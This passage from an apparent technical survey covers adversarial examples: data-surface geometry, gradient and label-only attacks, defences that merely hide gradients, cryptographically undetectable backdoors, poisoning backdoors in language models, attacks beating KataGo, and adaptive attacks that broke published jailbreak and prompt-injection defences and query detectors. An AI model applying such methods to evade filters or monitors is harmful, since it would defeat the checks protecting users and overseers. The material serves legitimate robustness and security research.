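For a fixed number of training points, the share of the tube covered by balls around them goes to zero as the codimension grows. One artificial task uses two flat squares of side 20, set 2 apart, with 450 training points in total. Balls of radius 1 around the points cover both squares completely, but by the exact version of the bound they cover at most 3.5% of the tube around the squares in 100 dimensions and 0.12% in 3,072. This is because almost all of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer edge, and a point 0.99 above the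 surface is within 1 of a training point only if that training point is almost directly beneath it.

In a second task, two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 lie in a plane inside a larger space. The best decision boundary is at distance 1 from both circles, whatever the dimension of the space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle and found that attacks succeeded more easily as they raised the codimension by adding dimensions in which the data did not vary. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point got nearly all of the same attacked points right at every codimension. High codimension therefore allows such errors but does not make them unavoidable.

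They also found that at least 88% of the attacks pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, both because the shortest route between the circles is itself perpendicular to both circles and because, in codimension 500, more than 99.9% of random directions would fall within the same 10°, compared with 93% of the attacks.

Adding dimensions doesn't always make a classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by 51. The disturbance needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the images grew from 4.6 to 31. This growth was roughly in proportion to the image's width, so the change per pixel stayed about the same.

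### The dimpled sheet

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how training might produce a boundary that runs close to the data everywhere. In their illustration, red and blue clusters form a chessboard pattern on a horizontal square halfway up a cube. The trained network's boundary is a nearly horizontal sheet that stays close to the square, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between clusters. An attacker can therefore change a red point's label by moving it slightly downwards, although the nearest blue cluster is much farther away.

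In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, and each correction moves it towards misclassified training points, so it soon lies close to the data surface. It then develops shallow dimples that put each point on the correct side. The dimples can be shallow because the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the surface, where no data constrain them. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from a test image to the boundary dropped within the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, although it was already small at the start.

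To test the account on photographs, Shamir and colleagues approximated the data surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. They then compared unrestricted attacks with attacks confined to the surface and attacks confined to directions off it. Attacks along the surface produced meaningful changes, such as painting an aeroplane to look like a bird, but had to be several times as long as unrestricted attacks. Attacks off the surface were at most 3% longer than unrestricted ones.

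| Images | k | n | Length of on-surface attack ÷ unrestricted attack | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and cars | 128 | 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, goldfish and white sharks | 3,584 | 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column gives the ratio that the formula for semi-random noise predicts if the k directions are random. The measured ratio was higher than that only on CIFAR-10, so these results do not show that networks in general are more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. The approximation was also coarse. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while an unrestricted attack needed a distance of only about 0.3.

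### A task with a known data surface

Kindermans and Staats avoided the approximation by inventing a task in which a classifier detects whether the curve in an image crosses itself. A program turns a list of random settings into 100 points on the curve and draws them on a 60 × 60 pixel grid. Each point has two coordinates, so the data surface has at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional space. The program can also compute the true label of any curve, including one an attacker has altered.

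Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million curves and attacked it in two ways. One attack changed the pixels directly. The other changed the settings, so every altered image was still a genuine drawing of a curve. They tried nine size limits for the second attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, and kept the most effective one.

| Training images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
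| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | On pixels, length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Clean | Along the data surface | 94.8% |
| With noise, σ = 0.08 | On pixels, length 0.15 | 92.84% |

Keeping the attack on the surface cut the error rate from 87% to about 5%. This is better evidence than the autoencoder comparison, because here the attacker could make up for having fewer directions by taking longer steps. Longer steps did not help, since they often changed the true label as well or made the curve easier to classify.

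The remaining errors also tended to be borderline cases, where a person might hesitate too. Of the curves that the network got wrong without any attack, 53% were within 0.01875 of a curve with the other label in the space of settings, compared with 6% of ordinary curves. Successful attacks along the surface tended to produce borderline cases as well, but attacks on pixels worked on almost any curve, including ones with a large and obvious crossing.

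Training with noise had nearly the same effect as confining the attacker to the surface. Kindermans and Staats explain that noise inflates the surface, so that attacked images fall inside the region covered by training. But the noise has a length of about 4.8 and almost never produces a copy within 0.15 of the original. The flat-boundary formula explains how such noise can still protect against an attack of length 0.15. If a network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.08, a flat boundary must be at least 0.19 away, just out of the attack's reach.

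This protection weakened at higher resolution. With 120 × 120 pixels, an attack of length 0.30, which changes each pixel by as much as before, reduced the accuracy of a noise-trained network to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely. They also note that a similar method worked much less well when Ford and colleagues tried it on photographs, where data are scarcer and labels less certain.

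### What noise reaches and held-out data do not

Random noise also moves an image off the data surface. On average, a share k/n of the noise's squared length lies along the surface, where k is the dimension of the surface and n is the dimension of the whole space. For n = 3,072, the share off the surface is 96% with Shamir and colleagues' k of 128 and more than 99% with k = 20. Since Gaussian noise can reach every part of the space, a noise test can find errors that no number of held-out photographs would reveal.

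Tanay and Griffin trained one classifier on 3s and 7s after rescaling the images so that every direction had the same variance, which greatly magnified directions in which the digits hardly vary. The classifier got only 1.5% of held-out images wrong, so its test error did not reveal that a disturbance of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer. Because its boundary is flat, adding even faint noise to such a digit would put about half of the noisy copies on the wrong side.

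Most errors that lie off the data surface are harder to find with random noise than with a deliberate attack. Random noise does move inputs off the surface, but it must be far larger than the attack's perturbation to reach a decision boundary there.

### Errors on the surface itself

Some errors exposed by attacks lie on the data surface. In the concentric-spheres experiment of Gilmer and colleagues, an attack confined to the spheres found errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the spheres have codimension 1 and that the training points covered them only sparsely. They add that networks were still vulnerable in their own experiment with circles, which the training points covered densely. The two experiments are compatible, because gaps in the training data can cause errors on the surface and high codimension leaves room for errors off it.

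Kindermans and Staats also discuss work by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, who found adversarial errors on approximate data surfaces for standard image datasets and predicted that these errors become rarer as ordinary test error falls. The curve task fits this prediction. At the higher resolution, where test accuracy rose to 99.59%, the best attack along the surface lowered it only to 98.62%. Some of the remaining errors were far from any point where the true label changes, so leaving the surface does not explain every adversarial error, even in this task.

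A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues poses a different difficulty. They attacked every training image so that a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the attacked images with those wrong labels. The new network labelled many unaltered test images correctly, and they concluded that the disturbances contain patterns that people do not notice but that do predict the label. If so, real images must vary at least slightly in the directions of these disturbances, so those directions cannot be entirely off the surface. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In their account, the attacked images form a displaced surface, and the new network's boundary first clings to it. The dimples that fit the wrong labels then bring the boundary back to roughly where the first network had it. They regard the two explanations as complementary.

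Whether adversarial examples lie off the data surface was an open question for years because nobody knows that surface for natural photographs. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the proposed explanations, found insufficient evidence that they do. Defences that tried to move attacked images back onto a learned surface mostly failed. Kindermans and Staats attribute this to the difficulty of learning the surface accurately.

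### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies measure the boundary around photographs without first locating the data surface. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest disturbance that changed each image's label, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. It also usually stayed short in random directions between the 50, although the measurements left out boundary points outside the permitted pixel range. For a network with standard training, even the disturbance in the 50th direction was hard to see.

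Paiton and colleagues conclude that errors do not sit in isolated pockets. Their result also rules out the simplest form of boundary tilting. Once a search has used the direction that points straight at a flat boundary, every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each image, so flat boundaries could explain at most nine of the 50 directions found. The boundary must therefore bend around the image, and Paiton and colleagues measured stronger curvature within these 50 directions than within random ones. The 50 directions still cover less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space.

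These distances depended far more on how a network was trained than on its test accuracy. One would expect this if much of the boundary lies in regions with no test data, but Paiton and colleagues did not check which of their directions lead off the data surface.

Salvatore and colleagues looked more directly at the space far from real images. They applied their method to CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and generated images from random static that strongly matched a given text. The results varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a string of meaningless letters gave about the same figure as "a photo of a bedroom". Off the surface, the extent of a matching region seems to depend little on what the text means. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the images generated for a class varied in about 250 dimensions, far more than real photographs do. In a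 few classes with unusually low figures, the generated images began to look like horses, dogs or deer. Lower figures were linked to greater robustness, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other, because training on attacked images could produce both.

Researchers continue to propose causes unrelated to the data surface. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the errors to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks remains untested at this scale, and Paiton and colleagues list it among questions for future work.

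## How an attacker finds errors that random sampling misses

Random sampling checks only whether the model labels each sampled input correctly. The scores the model uses to choose a label change gradually as the input changes, and they usually show the direction of the nearest errors long before the label becomes wrong. An attacker who follows these scores can reach a region that random noise would almost never hit.

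### Following the slope

The classifier's lead on an input is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any wrong class. The classifier is right as long as the lead is positive. The gradient of the lead is a list of n numbers, each giving the rate at which the lead changes as one coordinate of the input changes. Backpropagation, which is also used in ordinary training, computes all n numbers at once, with roughly the computation needed for a few classifications.

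Ford and colleagues looked for the nearest errors with projected gradient descent, in which the attacker follows this slope in short steps. Each step goes in the direction that reduces the lead fastest. After each step, the attacker shrinks the disturbance back to length ε if it has grown longer, then computes the slope again.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier's lead is 0.5 − w·v, where v is the disturbance and w is a list of 3,072 numbers with length 1. The product w·v is the distance moved towards the boundary, so the boundary is flat and r = 0.5. The attack starts from the image itself, with ε = 0.6 and a step length of 0.05, and each step reduces the lead by 0.05. After ten steps the two classes tie, and the eleventh step produces an error.

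Attackers often start from a random point instead, so that repeated searches don't all get stuck in the same place. If the search starts at the edge of the permitted ball, 0.6 from the image, in a direction that makes no progress towards the boundary, each step tips the disturbance a little towards the boundary, and the shrinking keeps its length at 0.6. The lead falls to 0.27 after five steps and 0.09 after ten, and the label changes at the fifteenth. A tester who draws points at random from the same ball should expect to need more than 10⁷⁹¹ draws to find an error. In two dimensions, about 25 draws would be enough, but the search still takes eleven or fifteen steps, depending on where it starts, because nothing in the calculation depends on the number of dimensions, n.

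The errors don't have to fill a half-space either. In an earlier example, the right class scored (z₁ − 0.5)² and the wrong class always scored 0.0001, so the errors formed a slab 0.02 wide. If z₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, a random draw hits the slab once in 50 attempts. Now start at z₁ = 0.9 and make each step one tenth of the slope, which removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. The search enters the slab at step 17. If the slab is only a billionth wide, random sampling needs about a billion draws and the search needs 92 steps. Here the number of draws grows in inverse proportion to the volume of the errors, while the number of steps grows only with the logarithm. (Steps of fixed length could jump right over such a slab, so the attacker has to shorten them near the end.)

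Sutton and colleagues prove that gradient-based search constructs attacks efficiently in their model of two overlapping balls. Their successful attacks on trained networks needed only one gradient calculation per image.

The search takes more work when a network's slope changes from place to place. It can also stop at a point where every short move increases the correct class's lead, even though an error lies farther away. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps per attack. A successful search proves that an error exists at the distance where it ended, but a failed search is only weak evidence that there are no errors nearby.

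### The price of seeing only the output

An attacker who can't see inside the network can't run backpropagation through it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes attackers who have the whole network, those who see its output scores, and those who see only the final label.

An attacker who can see the scores can measure the slope by changing one coordinate at a time and noting how the lead changes. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each coordinate. Measuring the slope again at each of the example's fifteen steps would take about 46,000 queries. Estimating it from a smaller number of random directions takes fewer queries but is less accurate.

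An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from small changes around the clean image, because the label stays the same. Small changes at the boundary do alter the label, so they help reveal which direction leads across it. Chen and colleagues therefore start with any image that already has a wrong label and move it towards the clean image until the label is about to flip. Each query halves the interval containing the boundary, so 20 queries locate it to within a millionth of the starting distance. They then try many tiny random steps from that point, reverse the sign of those that do not produce a wrong label, and average them all. Movements along the boundary largely cancel, so the average points roughly across it. They move the image in that direction, then use another halving search to bring it back to the boundary, usually closer to the clean image than before.

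For a flat boundary one can work out what this costs. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, which is also the share of each step that goes towards the boundary. Reaching a given c takes about

B ≈ (πn/2) × c²/(1 − c²)

label queries. For CIFAR-10, 49 queries typically give c = 0.1, and an attack in that direction needs to be only ten times as long as the shortest one. Guessing directions blindly, an attacker would need about 46 million guesses for an even chance of one that good. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers, averaging takes about 2,400 queries for c = 0.1 and 79,000 for c = 0.5. The cost of averaging grows in proportion to n, and the cost of guessing grows exponentially.

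In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about blind guessing from a looser bound of about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses for c = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. They also analyse a structured search that flips the direction of change for whole blocks of pixels and keeps a flip only if it brings the boundary closer. Neighbouring pixels often have slopes of the same sign, so the search can find the signs for many coordinates with one comparison. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that getting the signs right for only the 20–30% of coordinates with the steepest slopes is enough to fool a network on more than 70% of images.

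Averaging labels works only if the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the tiny steps. Chen and colleagues prove that the average points in the right direction as the steps shrink to zero, and they recommend a step size proportional to 1/n. Their guarantee for the whole search is weaker, because the search may end at a boundary point that is nearer than those around it but not the nearest overall.

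Queries also cost money, take time, and can reveal the attack. *STROKE* (2026) compares recent attacks at limits of 5,000 and 10,000 queries per image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a system that looks for suspicious sequences of similar queries. The system flagged attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. One of the attacks tested was a version of HopSkipJumpAttack designed to evade an earlier detector. A limit on queries protects a network only if the attacker can't copy it, because queries to a copy on the attacker's own machine aren't counted.

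### Errors with no slope leading to them

A search fails if nothing in the surroundings indicates where the error is. Suppose the lead is exactly 1 everywhere within 0.6 of a CIFAR-10 image, except in a ball of radius 0.01 around one hidden point, where it dips below zero. Outside that small ball the slope is zero, so a gradient search never leaves its starting point. The attacker has to guess at random, and a random draw from the larger ball lands in the smaller one with probability 10⁻⁵⁴⁶². Someone who already knows where the hidden point is can reach it in one step.

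A network with continuous scores can contain such a dip if its scores change steeply enough at the edge. We don't know how often ordinary training creates one, and experiments on known adversarial images can't settle the question. Tabacof and Valle found that adversarial images lie in fairly broad regions, but they studied only images produced by a search, so their sample could not include errors that no search can reach.

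### Defences that only hide the slope

A defence can also leave the errors where they are and remove the slope that gradient search follows. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the network sees the image. Most tiny changes to a pixel then have no effect, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient search stalls. But the boundary has hardly moved, so an attacker who finds another way to choose a direction will still cross it.

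Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed without proof that they withstood attackers with full access. Seven of the nine relied on hidden slopes. Some contained a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope, some changed the image or the network at random on every run, and some chained so many computations that the slope became extremely small or large.

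Athalye and colleagues found a way around each of these obstacles. For a rounding step, they computed the slope as if the step left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. For the randomized defences, they averaged the slope over many runs, and for the long chains, they rewrote the problem in other variables. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% on six of the seven defences. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55%, but they showed that its underlying principle offered no protection and that only imperfections in the implementation had hindered the attack.

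The two defences that did not hide the slope were both forms of adversarial training. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each coordinate by at most 8/255, and the new attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a hidden slope. One is that an attack that takes one big step does better than one that takes many small steps. Others are that an attack without access to the network beats one that has it, or that an attack fails even with no limit on the disturbance. If 100,000 or more random points near an image include an error but a gradient search there finds none, something is also wrong with the search. Other researchers then began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022)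 object that the signs don't appear in every case, so their absence doesn't prove that the slope isn't hidden, as Athalye and colleagues had already warned.

Ford and colleagues found a simpler check, which is to measure accuracy under Gaussian noise. They tested several published defences for ImageNet networks, including JPEG compression, coarser brightness levels and random resizing, all of which later attacks had broken. None of them improved accuracy under noise. If a defence had really pushed a roughly flat boundary farther away, it would also have lowered the error rate under noise. The test uses only the labels, so a hidden slope doesn't affect it, and the designers could have discovered the problem with an afternoon of random sampling.

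The check can be wrong. Their network for handwritten digits did worse under noise but still resisted small attacks, so a poor result under noise is only a reason for suspicion. An attack that needs only labels can serve as a second check, and Chen and colleagues recommend theirs for this.

### Errors that someone has planted

A hidden slope fails as a defence because the attacker can work around it, but cryptography can hide an error much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can change any application very slightly to get whichever decision they want.

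Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can undetectably alter any classifier in this way. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered classifier can't find an input on which they disagree, except with negligible probability. This holds for every tester that runs in polynomial time, whether it samples inputs at random or searches for them strategically. The altered classifier therefore has practically the same test accuracy as the original. Seeing some of the company's doctored applications doesn't help a client make new ones.

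A stronger result has been proved for two specific training methods, both of which rely on randomly chosen features. Even a client who inspects every weight and all the training data can't tell whether the trainer planted a backdoor. The trainer follows the prescribed method and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices and about structure hidden in random data are hard to solve.

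Nearly every input to such a classifier can have an error within a tiny distance ε, even though the noise error rate is negligible and no outsider can find a gradient that leads to these errors. Goldwasser and colleagues consider what would follow if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers and a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in one. The backdoored classifier would have an error next to every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a perfectly robust one. Outside testing alone could therefore never certify a classifier from an untrusted source as robust.

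The theorems concern errors that somebody plants on purpose. They don't imply that ordinary training produces such errors, or that the errors are permanent. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a client can sometimes limit or remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the true labels have a suitable mathematical structure.

The trainer also needs more control than an outsider usually has. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of some of its training data. If the model can learn the secret rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's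 reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. The defender still has to obtain the examples, which is difficult when the trigger is rare.

### Superhuman Go programs

Researchers found weaknesses in Go programs that nobody had planted and that years of ordinary play had not revealed. In Go, the attacker may make any legal move, so there is no norm or ε, and an error is a blunder that loses the game. The contrast between average and worst-case performance is still the same. Go ought to favour the defender, because the programs play far better than any human, the attacker has few options at each turn, and the programs train by playing against an opponent.

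In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends heavily on how many positions it examines per move. It had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

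Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute its slope. A program that loses every game has little to learn from, so they first trained theirs against early, weaker versions of KataGo with no search, then moved to stronger ones as it began to win. This sequence guided the program toward a successful attack, as the slope does in attacks on images.

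Wang and colleagues' first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then blocked this method with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

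The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play well beyond human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's, and amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

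KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network. It won 47% of games with a slightly different ring when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first, they trained the defender and the attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. They trained an attacker against each defender. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*,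 an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defending program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no special training | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
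| KataGo May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates rank the defences only roughly, because the attackers received different amounts of training, but the defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had already faced. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but in only 4% at 4,096.

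Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy but that the defence doesn't carry over to new ones. Most of the new attacks were still variations on the ring that differ only slightly to a human, and a beginner can learn to handle all of them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that there are combinatorially many possible ring positions and that an attacker has no reason to look further once one works. The December 2023 network also had an unrelated weakness. It would give away two stones for no reason, and an attacker that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

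*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Two programs were closely matched in direct play but finished 28 percentage points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The experiment included only one training run per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Language models and attackers who adapt

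Text gives an attacker no smooth slope to follow, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Attackers of language models can still try many texts, score how close each came to success, and build on the best. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this approach against 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for its user.

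The designers had mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of known attacks, or with automated attacks not tailored to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Testing on a fixed collection is much like random sampling. It shows how the defence handles those texts, but gives little evidence of how it would handle texts written by someone who had studied it.

Nasr and colleagues chose and adjusted an attack for each defence. In one kind of attack, a language model proposed texts and was trained on the results. In another, a language model rewrote the most successful texts over many generations. They also tried gradient-based attacks, which they found unreliable on text, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

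| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective instruction | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters out suspicious text | Above 90% |
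| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues broke the two remaining defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, in every case they tried. For the filters, the attacker could see the filter's confidence as well as its verdict, so even a failed attempt showed whether the attack was getting closer to success. Against MELON, an attacker who persisted with a general search, without knowing that the defence existed, succeeded 76% of the time. Knowing how the defence worked added 19 percentage points.

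The defences faced different benchmarks, so these numbers can't be used to rank them. They also don't measure how much computation the attacks needed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large amount of computing power. One well-known gradient-based attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimize a text of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A defence that forces attackers to use that much computation may still stop casual ones, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for this reason.

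Automated search on text is also much less dependable than gradient search on images. Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human participants on a subset of defences. The automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A low success rate for an automated attack on a language model may therefore mean only that the search was too weak.

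## What it takes to test for each kind of failure

A tester can ask how often random disturbances cause errors (the noise error rate μ) or how far away the nearest error is (the distance r). Random sampling and rare-event estimation measure μ. Attack search gives an upper bound on r, and formal proof gives a lower bound. These four methods require vastly different amounts of computation, and they also differ in what a tester may conclude when they find no errors.

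### How much a clean run of random samples shows

Suppose a tester draws N independent noisy copies of an image and the classifier labels all of them correctly. Each copy avoids an error with probability 1 − μ, so all N avoid one with probability (1 − μ)^N. This probability falls to 5% at

μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If μ were any higher, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that μ is at most 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

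The 100 noisy copies per image in *PRBench* can bound an image's noise error rate at about 3%, and the 2,000 copies that Sutton and colleagues drew can bound it at 0.15%. Ten million samples give 3 × 10⁻⁷, the bound for the concentric-spheres network after its error-free run. The rule doesn't depend on the dimension of the input, the size of the network or the shape of the error set. At 99.9% confidence the bound is 6.9/N, so the tester needs only 2.3 times as many samples for the same rate.

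The lower the rate, the more samples a test needs. To bound μ at 10⁻²⁰, the tester needs 3 × 10²⁰ clean samples, which would take about 9,500 years at a billion classifications a second. With ten million samples, a classifier whose rate is 10⁻¹⁰ and one whose rate is 10⁻²⁰ would each produce a clean run at least 99.9% of the time. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that sampling would then estimate both rates as zero. Measuring a rate takes more samples than bounding it. With N samples, the relative standard error is about 1/√(Nμ), so an estimate accurate to 10% needs 100/μ samples.

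If the decision boundary is flat, ten million noisy samples at σ = 0.1 with no misclassifications also imply that the boundary is at least 0.50 from the original input. If the boundary is not flat, they don't establish any minimum distance.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method that physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how often particles get through a barrier. Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Like gradient search, it relies on the classifier's lead, the right class's score minus the highest wrong one, but it needs only the scores and not their slope. It works as follows:

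1. Draw a large number of noisy copies of the image, say 10,000, and compute the lead for each.
2. Find the threshold that separates the tenth of the copies with the smallest leads from the rest. Discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move every copy many times by small random amounts, rejecting any move that would take its lead back above the threshold. A further accept-or-reject rule keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to the region below the threshold.
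5. Find a new threshold among the moved copies and repeat until it reaches zero, where errors begin.

Each round multiplies the estimate by one tenth, except the last, which multiplies it by the share of copies that are errors. If there are 19 full rounds and a tenth of the copies are errors in the twentieth, the estimate of μ is 10⁻²⁰.

For example, a flat boundary 0.93 from the image produces this rate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The best tenth of the first copies have moved at least 0.13 towards the boundary, the best tenth of the next population at least 0.23, and the best tenth of the one after that at least 0.31. The steps keep shrinking until the twentieth threshold reaches the boundary. With 1,000 moves per copy, a round takes about ten million classifications, so the whole estimate takes about 200 million. Random sampling would need more than 10²⁰. Each tenfold drop in the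 rate adds about one round to splitting but multiplies the number of classifications random sampling needs by ten.

When errors are impossible, the thresholds never reach zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment) and report zero.

They first tested it on a small six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had already formally proved which of 500 specified properties the network could violate. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, finding violations of 172 and none of the other 328. Random sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds and a sampling run about three minutes.

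Webb and colleagues then tested image networks under uniform noise. The largest was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for five million random samples. The two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for random sampling to find them. For rarer errors, they mainly checked whether the estimate stopped changing as they increased the number of moves. CIFAR-10 images needed more moves than handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many dimensions.

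Splitting needs the lead to shrink gradually on the way to an error, which plain sampling does not. In the earlier example of a hidden ball of errors surrounded by points with a lead of exactly 1, all the copies tie, so no threshold can separate the promising ones. A zero from splitting is therefore an estimate without the guarantee that the rule of three gives for plain sampling. A positive result is more reliable, because the procedure ends with actual misclassified inputs.

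Webb and colleagues also concede that μ may be the wrong quantity when there is a real adversary, because the adversary can use errors that are less probable than the chosen minimum or even have measure zero.

Later researchers have sped up such estimators by using information from inside the network. Wang and colleagues list extensions to colour shifts, geometric changes and image-generating models.

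### Rare outputs of language models

Even without an attacker, a failure rate far too low for a test set to measure can matter if a system handles enough requests. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ means one failure a day on average. If failures are independent, about 63% of days have at least one.

If a developer wants to show by sampling, with 95% confidence, that the chance of any failure during a period of use is at most 5%, the rule of three implies a test with no failures on about 58 times as many requests as the system will receive in that period. For one day of use at a billion requests, the test needs about 58 billion requests.

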